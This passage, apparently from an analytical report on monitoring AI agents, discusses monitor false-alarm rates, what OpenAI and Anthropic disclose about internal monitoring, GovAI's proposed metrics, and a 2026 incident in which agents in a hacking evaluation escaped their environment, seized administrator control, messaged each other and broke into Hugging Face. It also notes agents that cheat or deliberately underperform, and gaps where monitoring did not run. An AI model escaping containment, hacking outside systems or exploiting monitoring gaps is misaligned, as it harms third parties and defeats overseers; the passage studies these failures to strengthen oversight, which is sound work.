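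That ratio holds only at a prevalence of 7.7%, which is high because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents into breaking the rules. If 1% of actions were violations and the error rates stayed the same, each additional violation caught would bring about 74 more false alarms. At 0.1%, it would bring about 750, and precision would be 1.2% for the first configuration and 0.7% for the second. An operator who followed the recommendation for high-stakes work without checking the prevalence could end up with more alerts than analysts can review.

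Having people review every flag would also be hard with either configuration. At a false-alarm rate of 7.2% per action, a harmless session of average length (49 actions) would have between three and four false alarms, and if errors were independent, 97% of such sessions would have at least one. The models cost $3 to $4 per thousand actions, whereas reviewing the first configuration's roughly 130 alerts per thousand actions at $15 each would cost about $2,000.

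Some of these alarms are debatable, since the testers disagreed on 11.9% of the actions. When Caldwell and colleagues scored each tester against the majority of the others, the average F1 was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the best model. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

### What AI companies report about their own agents

AI companies also monitor the agents that their staff use. Most of this monitoring is offline, which means a model reads a transcript after the agent has acted and people review some of what it flags.

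OpenAI published an account of its monitoring system in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, the company had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent that schemes against its developers.

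By these numbers, between one session in 10,000 and one in 100,000 raised an alert. One analyst could read all of the roughly seven alerts a day, but the flag rate doesn't measure how many alerts were correct or how many incidents the monitor missed.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) combines figures from several Anthropic publications. Monitors on the company's most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. After automatic filtering and summarising, people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is one in 2,000 of those flagged and at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

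The filters therefore do nearly all of the triage. If people find no real incidents in their 50 transcripts, they learn little about the other 99,950, because the filters chose the 50. If staff also read 50 flagged transcripts chosen at random and found nothing, then by the rule of three, up to about 6% of the flags, or 6,000 a week, could still be real incidents. A larger random sample would narrow this range considerably and take little extra staff time.

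It is also unclear how well the monitors perform at such a low flag rate. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested monitors on agents that cheated at tasks or deliberately performed badly. The best caught around 80% to 90% of these runs at a false-positive rate of 5%, but METR saw significant room for improvement where operators can accept very few false positives. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. At a 5% false-positive rate, at least 2.5 million of them would be false alarms, 25 times the number Anthropic's monitors flag. METR measured recall for other monitors at a much looser threshold, so its figures can't be used as estimates for Anthropic's monitors.

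*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that outsiders can't judge from published figures how effective monitoring is at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of these attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently. As GovAI points out, this is weak evidence of effectiveness if employees notice only the obvious cases.

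What outsiders need is the recall of the whole process:

share of attacks stopped in time = share of activity monitored × monitor's recall × share of flagged attacks that pass the filters × reviewers' recall × share of confirmed attacks that staff stop in time

Each factor applies to the attacks that remain after the previous step, and the first should be the share of attacks that take place where a monitor is running. With invented values of 99%, 90%, 60%, 90% and 80%, staff would stop 38% of attacks in time, but a company that published only the second factor would report 90%.

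GovAI's recommendations cover most of this chain. It asks companies to report:

- the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
- the share of synthetic attacks that the process sends to a person;
- the share of those that reviewers escalate;
- the time between an attack and its detection.

It also calls for synthetic attacks that resemble those a company might face, since the second and third figures are otherwise uninformative. The list omits precision, which would help show whether a company could lower its threshold without overwhelming its reviewers.

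Monitoring can cover nearly all traffic and still miss the part where an attack happens. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its monitoring, but adds that the company's monitors for agents' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. METR likewise found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed traffic from outside Claude Code, as well as all calls to subagents, the helpers to which an agent delegates work.

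There is even less evidence about human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps, and note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. They propose placing deliberate flaws throughout agents' activity and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

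### The alert of 27 June

Even this test could miss the failure that occurred at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. That July, agents in an internal test of hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes several earlier warnings.

On 26 June, agents took control of a server in OpenAI's research environment. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network. Responders correctly traced the activity to the hacking evaluation. They also found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

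The activity continued until the server failed late on 4 July. Responders took the server offline after a second alert on 5 July led them to discover that the agents had administrator-level control. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. After a third alert on 19 July, OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face and began containing it on 20 July, more than three weeks after the first alert.

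The alert of 27 June was a success by most measures of detection, since it was a true positive, it came within about a day, and a person investigated it and identified the source. The mistake was in the decision that followed. The staff may have regarded the scanning as what SOC analysts call a benign trigger, because an evaluation of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack. OpenAI also writes that the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response.

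Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have given staff two weeks before the break-in to work out what the agents were doing. It might not have prevented the intrusion, because the response on 5 July was much stronger and agents still found another way out after the evaluations resumed. OpenAI concludes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

After the incident, OpenAI ran its products' automatic review system on some of the agents' transcripts and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This result is encouraging about recall, but the test used known attacks. In an evaluation where every agent is trying to hack something, the same system might also flag a large share of the permitted actions, and staff could learn to dismiss its alerts.

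GovAI's proposed time measure ends at detection, so it would count the June alert as a delay of about a day. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring until somebody has dealt with the problem, and divide the total into the time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. They apply this to another OpenAI incident, in September 2026. The monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. Instant detection would have shortened the total of roughly 168 minutes by only 15 minutes.

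Response times can also grow suddenly when many alerts arrive together. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 5,000 flags from one incident could take years to clear if people reviewed 50 a week. This is probably too pessimistic, because reviewers who have handled 50 a week may be able to handle more. At 15 minutes each, ten analysts could read 5,000 transcripts in about 16 working days. That would still be far too slow to stop an agent that is already acting, so in an emergency staff would need to be able to stop a whole group of agents before reading every alert. A drill with simulated attacks can test this only if it continues until someone stops the agents and the organizers record how long that took.
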